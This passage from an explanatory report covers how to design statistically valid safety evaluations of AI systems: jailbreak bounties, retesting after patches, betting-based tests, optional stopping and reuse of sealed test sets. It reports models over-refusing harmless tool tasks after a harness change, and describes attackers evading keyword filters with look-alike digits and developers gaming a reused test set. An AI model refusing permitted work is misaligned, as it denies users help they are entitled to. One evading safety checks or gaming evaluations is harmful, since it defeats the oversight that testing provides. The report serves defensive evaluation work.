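OpenAI has also changed the challenge, which makes its bounties hard to compare. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI (2025) set ten questions and offered a second prize of $10,000 for getting the model to answer them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also used ten questions. All else being equal, it is easier to get a model to answer five questions than ten, so a winner in 2026 would not show that the safeguards had become worse.

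In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It planned to stop accepting GPT-5.5 jailbreaks after 27 July and move on to GPT-5.6. These changes make sense for finding weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a jailbreak bounty as one way to track risk after release. To use a bounty as a final test, a developer would have to run it on a frozen version before release, pay entrants for a minimum number of hours, and publish how many people tried, how long they spent and how successful they were.

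### When the final test finds a dangerous flaw

Suppose a system passes on all 408 prompts, but on the last day of testing a red-teamer finds a method that reliably extracts instructions for a weapon. The prompt result is still accurate, but attackers don't pick their methods at random, and many would use this one once it spread. The developer should void the pass, repair the flaw and treat the repaired system as a new version.

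How much to retest depends on what changed and what the test costs. Automated tests are usually cheap enough to repeat in full on new prompts, so the developer mainly has to decide how much expert time to spend. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| Change | Automated test | Expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected typing error on a help page | None | None |
| One new rule in a filter | Full test on new prompts | Two experts for two days, on the new rule and variations of the flaw |
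| A retrained filter or model | Full test on new prompts | The whole original budget |

Every retest should also include harmless requests. Whenever the keyword rules in version 21 of Enmo Safety's harness found nothing, the harness sent the model a message saying no sign of harm had been found. Attackers could evade the rules by replacing letters with similar-looking digits, and the model then received this reassurance. On disguised attacks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of the harmful tool tasks without the harness and 16 percent with it.

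Rewording the message brought Haiku's rate back to zero. But removing or rewording it raised the rate at which all four tested models refused harmless tool tasks, by 4 to 28 percentage points. A retest that used only the disguised attacks would not have shown this increase. Khan and colleagues adopted the new wording in version 22 but didn't run their usual acceptance test on that version, so version 12's held-out results don't apply to it.

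The plan's error budget has to cover retests too.

As NAAIMES summarises it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. A developer that patches its filter after the final test and cites the old result would have to show that the result still holds for the patched system.

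A passing result can also go out of date without any patch. UK AISI notes that outside advances, such as new agent software or new ways round safeguards, can let users get more out of a model. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is heading above its limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They chose the month arbitrarily, but in their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. They say a month would be too slow for an attack that needs only a few days.

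## Evaluation designs that stay valid while the system changes

A developer who wants to keep patching a system and still make a safety claim at the end faces two statistical problems: looking at the results too often, and changing the system between looks. Statisticians have a good general solution to the first. Their solutions to the second are narrower and require developers to use more test items, accept less information or spend more time.

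### Betting against an unsafe system

Alpha spending, which trials use to divide their permitted error among several looks at the data, works only if the results don't influence when the team looks. An anytime-valid test lets the team look after every attempt and stop for any reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains these tests as bets. A gambler bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call the winnings an e-value, and large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

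Suppose a developer wants to show that an assistant fails on fewer than 1 percent of attacks. The gambler bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 1 percent or higher, and guesses that the true rate is 0.2 percent. The stake starts at 1. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. On average, the stake stays the same if the true rate is exactly 1 percent and shrinks if the rate is higher.

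The assistant passes if the stake ever reaches 20. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would mean that gamblers end up with more than 1 on average. This result, called Ville's inequality, keeps the risk of a false pass at or below 5 percent however often the team checks the stake.

After 200 harmless answers, the stake is 5.0. If the next answer is harmful, the stake falls back to 1.0, and the assistant needs another 373 harmless answers to pass. The table compares this bet with ordinary tests that fix the number of attempts and permitted failures in advance.

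| Harmful answers | Attempts needed, fixed plan | Attempts needed, bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The bet needs about a quarter more attempts. In return, the team doesn't have to choose a row before it starts.

A confidence sequence extends the betting method from testing to estimation. The team runs a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the stake has never reached 20 times its starting value. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate stays in this range throughout the test. If the team spreads its guesses about the rate evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the upper limit is 7.3 percent after 100 attempts without a failure, 1.8 percent after 500 and 0.99 percent after 1,000. A test analyzed once, at a sample size fixed in advance, would give 3.0, 0.6 and 0.3 percent. Concentrating the guesses on low rates would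 narrow the gap.

### Why a patch breaks the bet

The guarantee covers stopping at any time while testing one fixed system, but it doesn't by itself allow patching. Suppose version 1 has a true failure rate of 0.1 percent and gives 250 harmless answers in a row, which raises the stake to 7.5. The developer then loosens the filter, and version 2 fails on 1.5 percent of attacks. If the team carries the stake over, version 2 needs only 123 harmless answers in a row to pass. It has a 16 percent chance of doing so, more than three times the permitted risk.

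The stake would still support the claim that at least one of the two versions was below 1 percent, but the developer wants to release version 2. Each version therefore needs its own stake, and all the stakes must share one error budget. With three versions, each can start with a third of the original stake, which must then grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold. Each version also needs new prompts, because anytime-valid tests don't correct for engineers learning from old ones.

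*PACE* (2026) applies an anytime-valid test to every change that a self-modifying agent proposes, comparing the new version with the current one on the same tasks. The test limits the chance of error in each decision, but not over the whole run. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the test will accept about five.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

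The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a tool called optstop in 2026, mainly to save compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, and that a fixed number of runs wastes many of those tokens on questions whose answers are already clear.

The tool regularly calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. By default, it stops when the 97 percent interval is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each. All the runs went ahead while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have avoided 57 to 97 percent of the runs overall, and 59 to 84 percent in the pass/fail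 tests. The scores at that point differed from the scores for all the runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points and at most 2.2.

Stopping an evaluation when its estimate is precise is safer than stopping when the result looks good, but it can still favour lucky results. An interval for a failure rate narrows faster when no failures have appeared, so a run that happens to miss rare failures will tend to end sooner. Pilditch therefore requires an interval five times narrower when the success rate is below 1 percent. This requirement protects a safety test only if the evaluator counts a successful attack as a "success". If the evaluator counts safe answers instead, a system that is safe 99.5 percent of the time gets no extra testing.

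In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. The method also assumes that the model behaves consistently during the evaluation, so the model can't be patched partway through. The method seems well suited to exploratory tests and comparisons of ability, but its default settings are too loose to confirm a failure rate below 1 percent.

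### Whether a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies stopping early with the Stopping Rule Principle. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior (what the analyst believed beforehand) with the probability of the observed data. Suppose two teams each see three harmful answers in 800 attempts, but one had planned 800 attempts and the other stopped because the result looked good. If the teams share a prior, a Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both results. A frequentist trusts the second team's result less, because frequentists judge a method by how often it would err if repeated.

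Checking results after every attempt can pass a system that does not meet the safety threshold. Suppose a developer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, updates after each attempt, and passes the system once there is a 95 percent probability that its failure rate is below 1 percent. A system that fails on exactly 1 percent of attacks would have about a 13 percent chance of passing within 1,050 attempts, and would eventually pass if testing never ended.

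The Bayesian can answer that the 95 percent is still correct on average for systems drawn from the prior. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder that supports this answer. Rouder generated 40,000 data sets, half under each of two hypotheses, and stopped adding to each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The stated odds were accurate. Among data sets with odds of 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as the other.

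The simulation works because Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald point out that most researchers use convenient default priors that they wouldn't bet on, and that the stated odds can then be wrong under optional stopping. The developer's prior has this weakness because it assigns no less probability to a failure rate of 60 percent than to one of 1.2 percent, although a patched system is much more likely to be near the threshold.

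*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces much of the dispute to three different meanings of "handling" optional stopping. It can mean that the calculation doesn't depend on the stopping rule, that the stated odds are right on average, or that false positives stay rare. Someone relying on a safety threshold needs the third, which some Bayesian methods provide. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), testers can check a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data, after every observation. If the prior is a genuine probability distribution and testers reject the null hypothesis only when the factor reaches 20, the false positive rate stays below 5 percent. The bet described above is a Bayes factor with a prior that puts all its weight on 0.2 percent.

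A lower threshold gives much weaker protection. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a simulation by John Kruschke in which stopping on a Bayes factor wrongly rejected the hypothesis that a coin was fair in just over 20 percent of sequences. By Ville's inequality, the threshold must have been below about 5.

Drug regulators have found a practical compromise between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 accepts Bayesian designs but expects companies to calculate the designs' error rates in advance, often by simulation. A safety team could calculate its evaluation's error rates in the same way for systems just above its threshold. Under either school of statistics, the team still could not treat results from an old version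 as results from a new one.

### How REUSE accepts patches on a reused test set

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, lets a team test successive versions on one sealed set. For a safety filter it would work like this:

1. Engineers build one or more candidate patches using their own attacks, which they can study freely.
2. An evaluator runs the current version and each candidate on the same sealed prompts.
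3. The evaluator counts the prompts on which only the candidate is safe (wins) and those on which only the current version is safe (losses), and ignores the rest.
4. A sign test gives the chance of at least that many wins if each disagreement were a coin toss.
5. If the chance is below that round's allowance, the candidate becomes the current version. If several candidates qualify, the one with the largest measured improvement wins.
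6. The engineers learn only which candidate the evaluator accepted, if any.

With a total error budget α and *K* candidates per round, the allowance for each candidate in round *t*, after *p* earlier promotions, is

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds from the previous *t* − 1. The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, and the last two count the possible histories and candidates.

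With a 5 percent budget and one candidate per round, the allowance in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1), or 1.25 percent. In round 5, after two promotions, it is 0.05 / (30 × 12 × 6), or 0.0023 percent.

The second calculation uses 6 because the two promotions could have happened in any two of the first four rounds. Each of those six histories might have led the engineers to a different current version and fifth patch. The sealed prompts influence the engineers only through the history of decisions, so each of the six possible comparisons is a fair test on its own. But that history could still lead the engineers to the comparison in which the new patch looks better by chance. REUSE guards against this by keeping the total risk over all six within the budget.

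Small improvements are hard to prove in later rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 sealed prompts, and a patch cuts the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent without breaking anything. It should win on about 10 prompts and lose on none. If the whole allowance goes to the sign test, round 1 requires 7 wins without a loss, which the patch has an 87 percent chance of achieving. Round 5 requires 16, and the chance is about 5 percent. (REUSE actually reserves part of the allowance for estimating how much the system has improved, so the requirements are slightly stricter.)

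Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification task, not a safety problem. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran every method 30 times at each of two test sizes. "Best-of-K" accepted the change with the largest positive gain. The Bonferroni rule divided the 5 percent error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

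| Test items | Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all 30 runs | Final improvement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Best-of-K | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 2,000 | Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| 2,000 | REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| 10,000 | Best-of-K | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 10,000 | Bonferroni | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
| 10,000 | REUSE | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

A promotion counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate items. About 19 percent of best-of-K's promotions were false with the smaller test set, but its final classifier was as good as REUSE's. Accepting some useless changes did little harm here because the good ones outweighed them.

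Bonferroni also produced no false promotions, even though it doesn't correct for candidates that depend on earlier results. The evidence that REUSE controls this dependence is therefore the mathematical proof, and the experiment mainly supports REUSE as a way to make faster progress on a small test set.

REUSE also does not replace a release test, because it shows only that each accepted version is better than the last. A system whose failure rate falls from 10 percent to 6 percent may still be too dangerous to release.

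### Lessons from medical software

Medical regulators face the same problem when a company keeps updating an approved program. China's regulator requires companies to lock the algorithm while a device is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The regulator normally reviews every algorithm change, but retraining on new data needs a review only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. A real decline could therefore go unreviewed if the test is too small to detect it.

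The choice of comparison also matters. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company whose updates gradually made its software worse. Each update lost 2.5 percentage points on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and gained 1.25 on the other. An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

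| Approval rule | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a shared error budget | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update only with the previous one allowed bio-creep, in which small permitted losses add up. However, this rule did slightly better than the others in a simulation where updates alternately improved and declined. Comparing every update with the original version did badly in that simulation because it let the program get much worse after the early improvements.

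A fixed threshold, such as a 1 percent failure rate, stops bio-creep only in the measure it covers. If each patch is allowed to raise refusals of harmless requests by one percentage point, ten patches could raise them by ten points, so the developer should also set a fixed limit for refusals.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) examines successive model updates tested on the same data, when the developer learns only whether each update is approved. In one simulation, a developer tried to exploit 100 test cases by making 50 modifications, none of them a real improvement. Testing each at the 10 percent significance level approved at least one inferior version 75 percent of the time. By the end, the tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in the model's accuracy score, but the true score had fallen by 0.025 on average.

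Like REUSE, their solution counts the possible histories of decisions, but it also recycles the error budget. When a version passes, its share of the budget moves to later tests. A correct pass uses none of the permitted risk, and after a wrong pass, later errors don't count against the budget because it limits only the chance of a first error. Their best method also has the developer specify in advance how it expects to generate updates. The more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the more good updates the method can approve. With 800 test cases and 15 tests of mostly useful updates, it approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under a plain Bonferroni correction.

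### A full campaign

These ideas can be combined into a simple plan for the developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 percent:

1. Before red-teaming begins, the developer registers the claim, the scoring rule and a limit of three final attempts. An outside evaluator prepares three sealed batches of 408 prompts, built as the previous section described.
2. For two months, red-teamers attack the system and engineers patch it as often as they like. None of these results count towards the claim.
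3. The developer freezes version 16, and the evaluator runs the first batch. Three answers are harmful, so the version fails.
4. The evaluator retires the batch and gives the engineers the transcripts. They repair the weaknesses, explore for another two weeks and freeze version 19.
5. The second batch produces no harmful answers. The developer releases version 19 and reports both attempts.

As in the registered plan described earlier, testing each version on a batch of 408 prompts limits its chance of a false pass to 1.67 percent, which keeps the total chance over three attempts within 5 percent. With the usual 299 prompts per batch, the total would be 14 percent.

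The table gives the chance of passing when every version submitted has the same true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Passes one batch | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 82% | 99% |

The developer should therefore aim well below 1 percent before freezing a version. It could also divide the budget unequally. If it is confident in its first candidate, it could allow 3 percent for that attempt and 1 percent for each of the other two, which would require batches of 349, 459 and 459 prompts.

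The third batch is still sealed and can be used to test the next update. If the plan provided for recycling, the 1.67 percent from the successful attempt would move to that test. The update could then pass with 339 harmless answers instead of 408.

The evaluator could also replace the 408-prompt rule with a separate betting test for each version. If the evaluator guesses that a version fails 0.2 percent of the time, the version would pass after 509 attempts with no failures or 710 with one. This helps when new prompts are easy to produce and the developer doesn't want a single failure to end a version's test.

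### Cost and rare harms

Allowing three attempts instead of one makes each batch about 36 percent larger, and allowing ten makes it 77 percent larger. Preparing a new batch each time costs more than this increase in size. Running all 1,224 prompts in the three batches is affordable if each is a single question scored by a model. If each is a long agent task costing $50, running them would cost about $61,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

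Random sampling is impractical for rare harms. If a developer has three attempts at the test, each batch would need 40,942 prompts without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Even rates that low can matter, because attackers can try many times. For the most serious harms, a developer will have to rely more on expert searches, limits on repeated attempts and monitoring after release. The sealed test can still catch more common failures.

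### Attackers who adapt

A sealed batch covers only the attacks that people had thought of when they built it. Skilled testers can find others by adapting to the frozen version, and anytime-valid tests allow this as long as the system stays the same. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor chooses each kind of input after seeing the earlier results. The auditor bets that the system performs below a threshold on that kind of input, and the system fails the audit if the stake reaches 20.

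Passing takes longer because the auditor must use up a search budget set in advance before a second bet can show that the auditor's chosen inputs are not a weakness. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weakness.

In their simulations, a pass depended heavily on the auditor. When they gave a system a hidden weakness in chemistry questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed it, but an auditor who already knew the weakness could expose it with 15 to 25 questions. The experiments looked only for weaknesses affecting at least 5 percent of inputs, so a pass would be little evidence that the system could resist a single jailbreak.

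Attackers also change after release, which can undermine even a well-planned series of tests. In a simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon, the ranking of versions kept changing, and bad updates looked good at times. A policy with a shared error budget ended with sensitivity and specificity of about 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for the original program. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such error control works only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A developer therefore needs to add recent attacks to its sealed batches and date its claims.

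### Whether pass-or-fail feedback slows repairs

Engineers may still be able to fix a system when the evaluator tells them only that it failed, because they would have all the attacks from the exploratory phase. In the REUSE experiment, the language model could similarly get detailed feedback on 20,000 development examples, and withholding the scores did not reduce the final improvement. But if the sealed prompts exposed a trick that nobody tried during exploration, the engineers would have little idea what to fix.

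The worked campaign avoids this problem by giving engineers the transcripts of a failed batch and using a new batch for the next attempt, which must not share scenarios or source prompts with the old one. If prompts are too scarce, the evaluator can reuse one sealed batch of 408 for all three attempts and reveal only "fail" until the first pass. In the REUSE formula, C(*t* − 1, 0) is always 1, because there is only one possible history with no promotions. The developer can therefore either write 816 more prompts or patch without knowing what failed.

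Some failures are too dangerous to keep from the engineers. If a sealed prompt extracts working instructions for a weapon from a system that people are already using, the evaluator should report the failure immediately and replace the batch of prompts.
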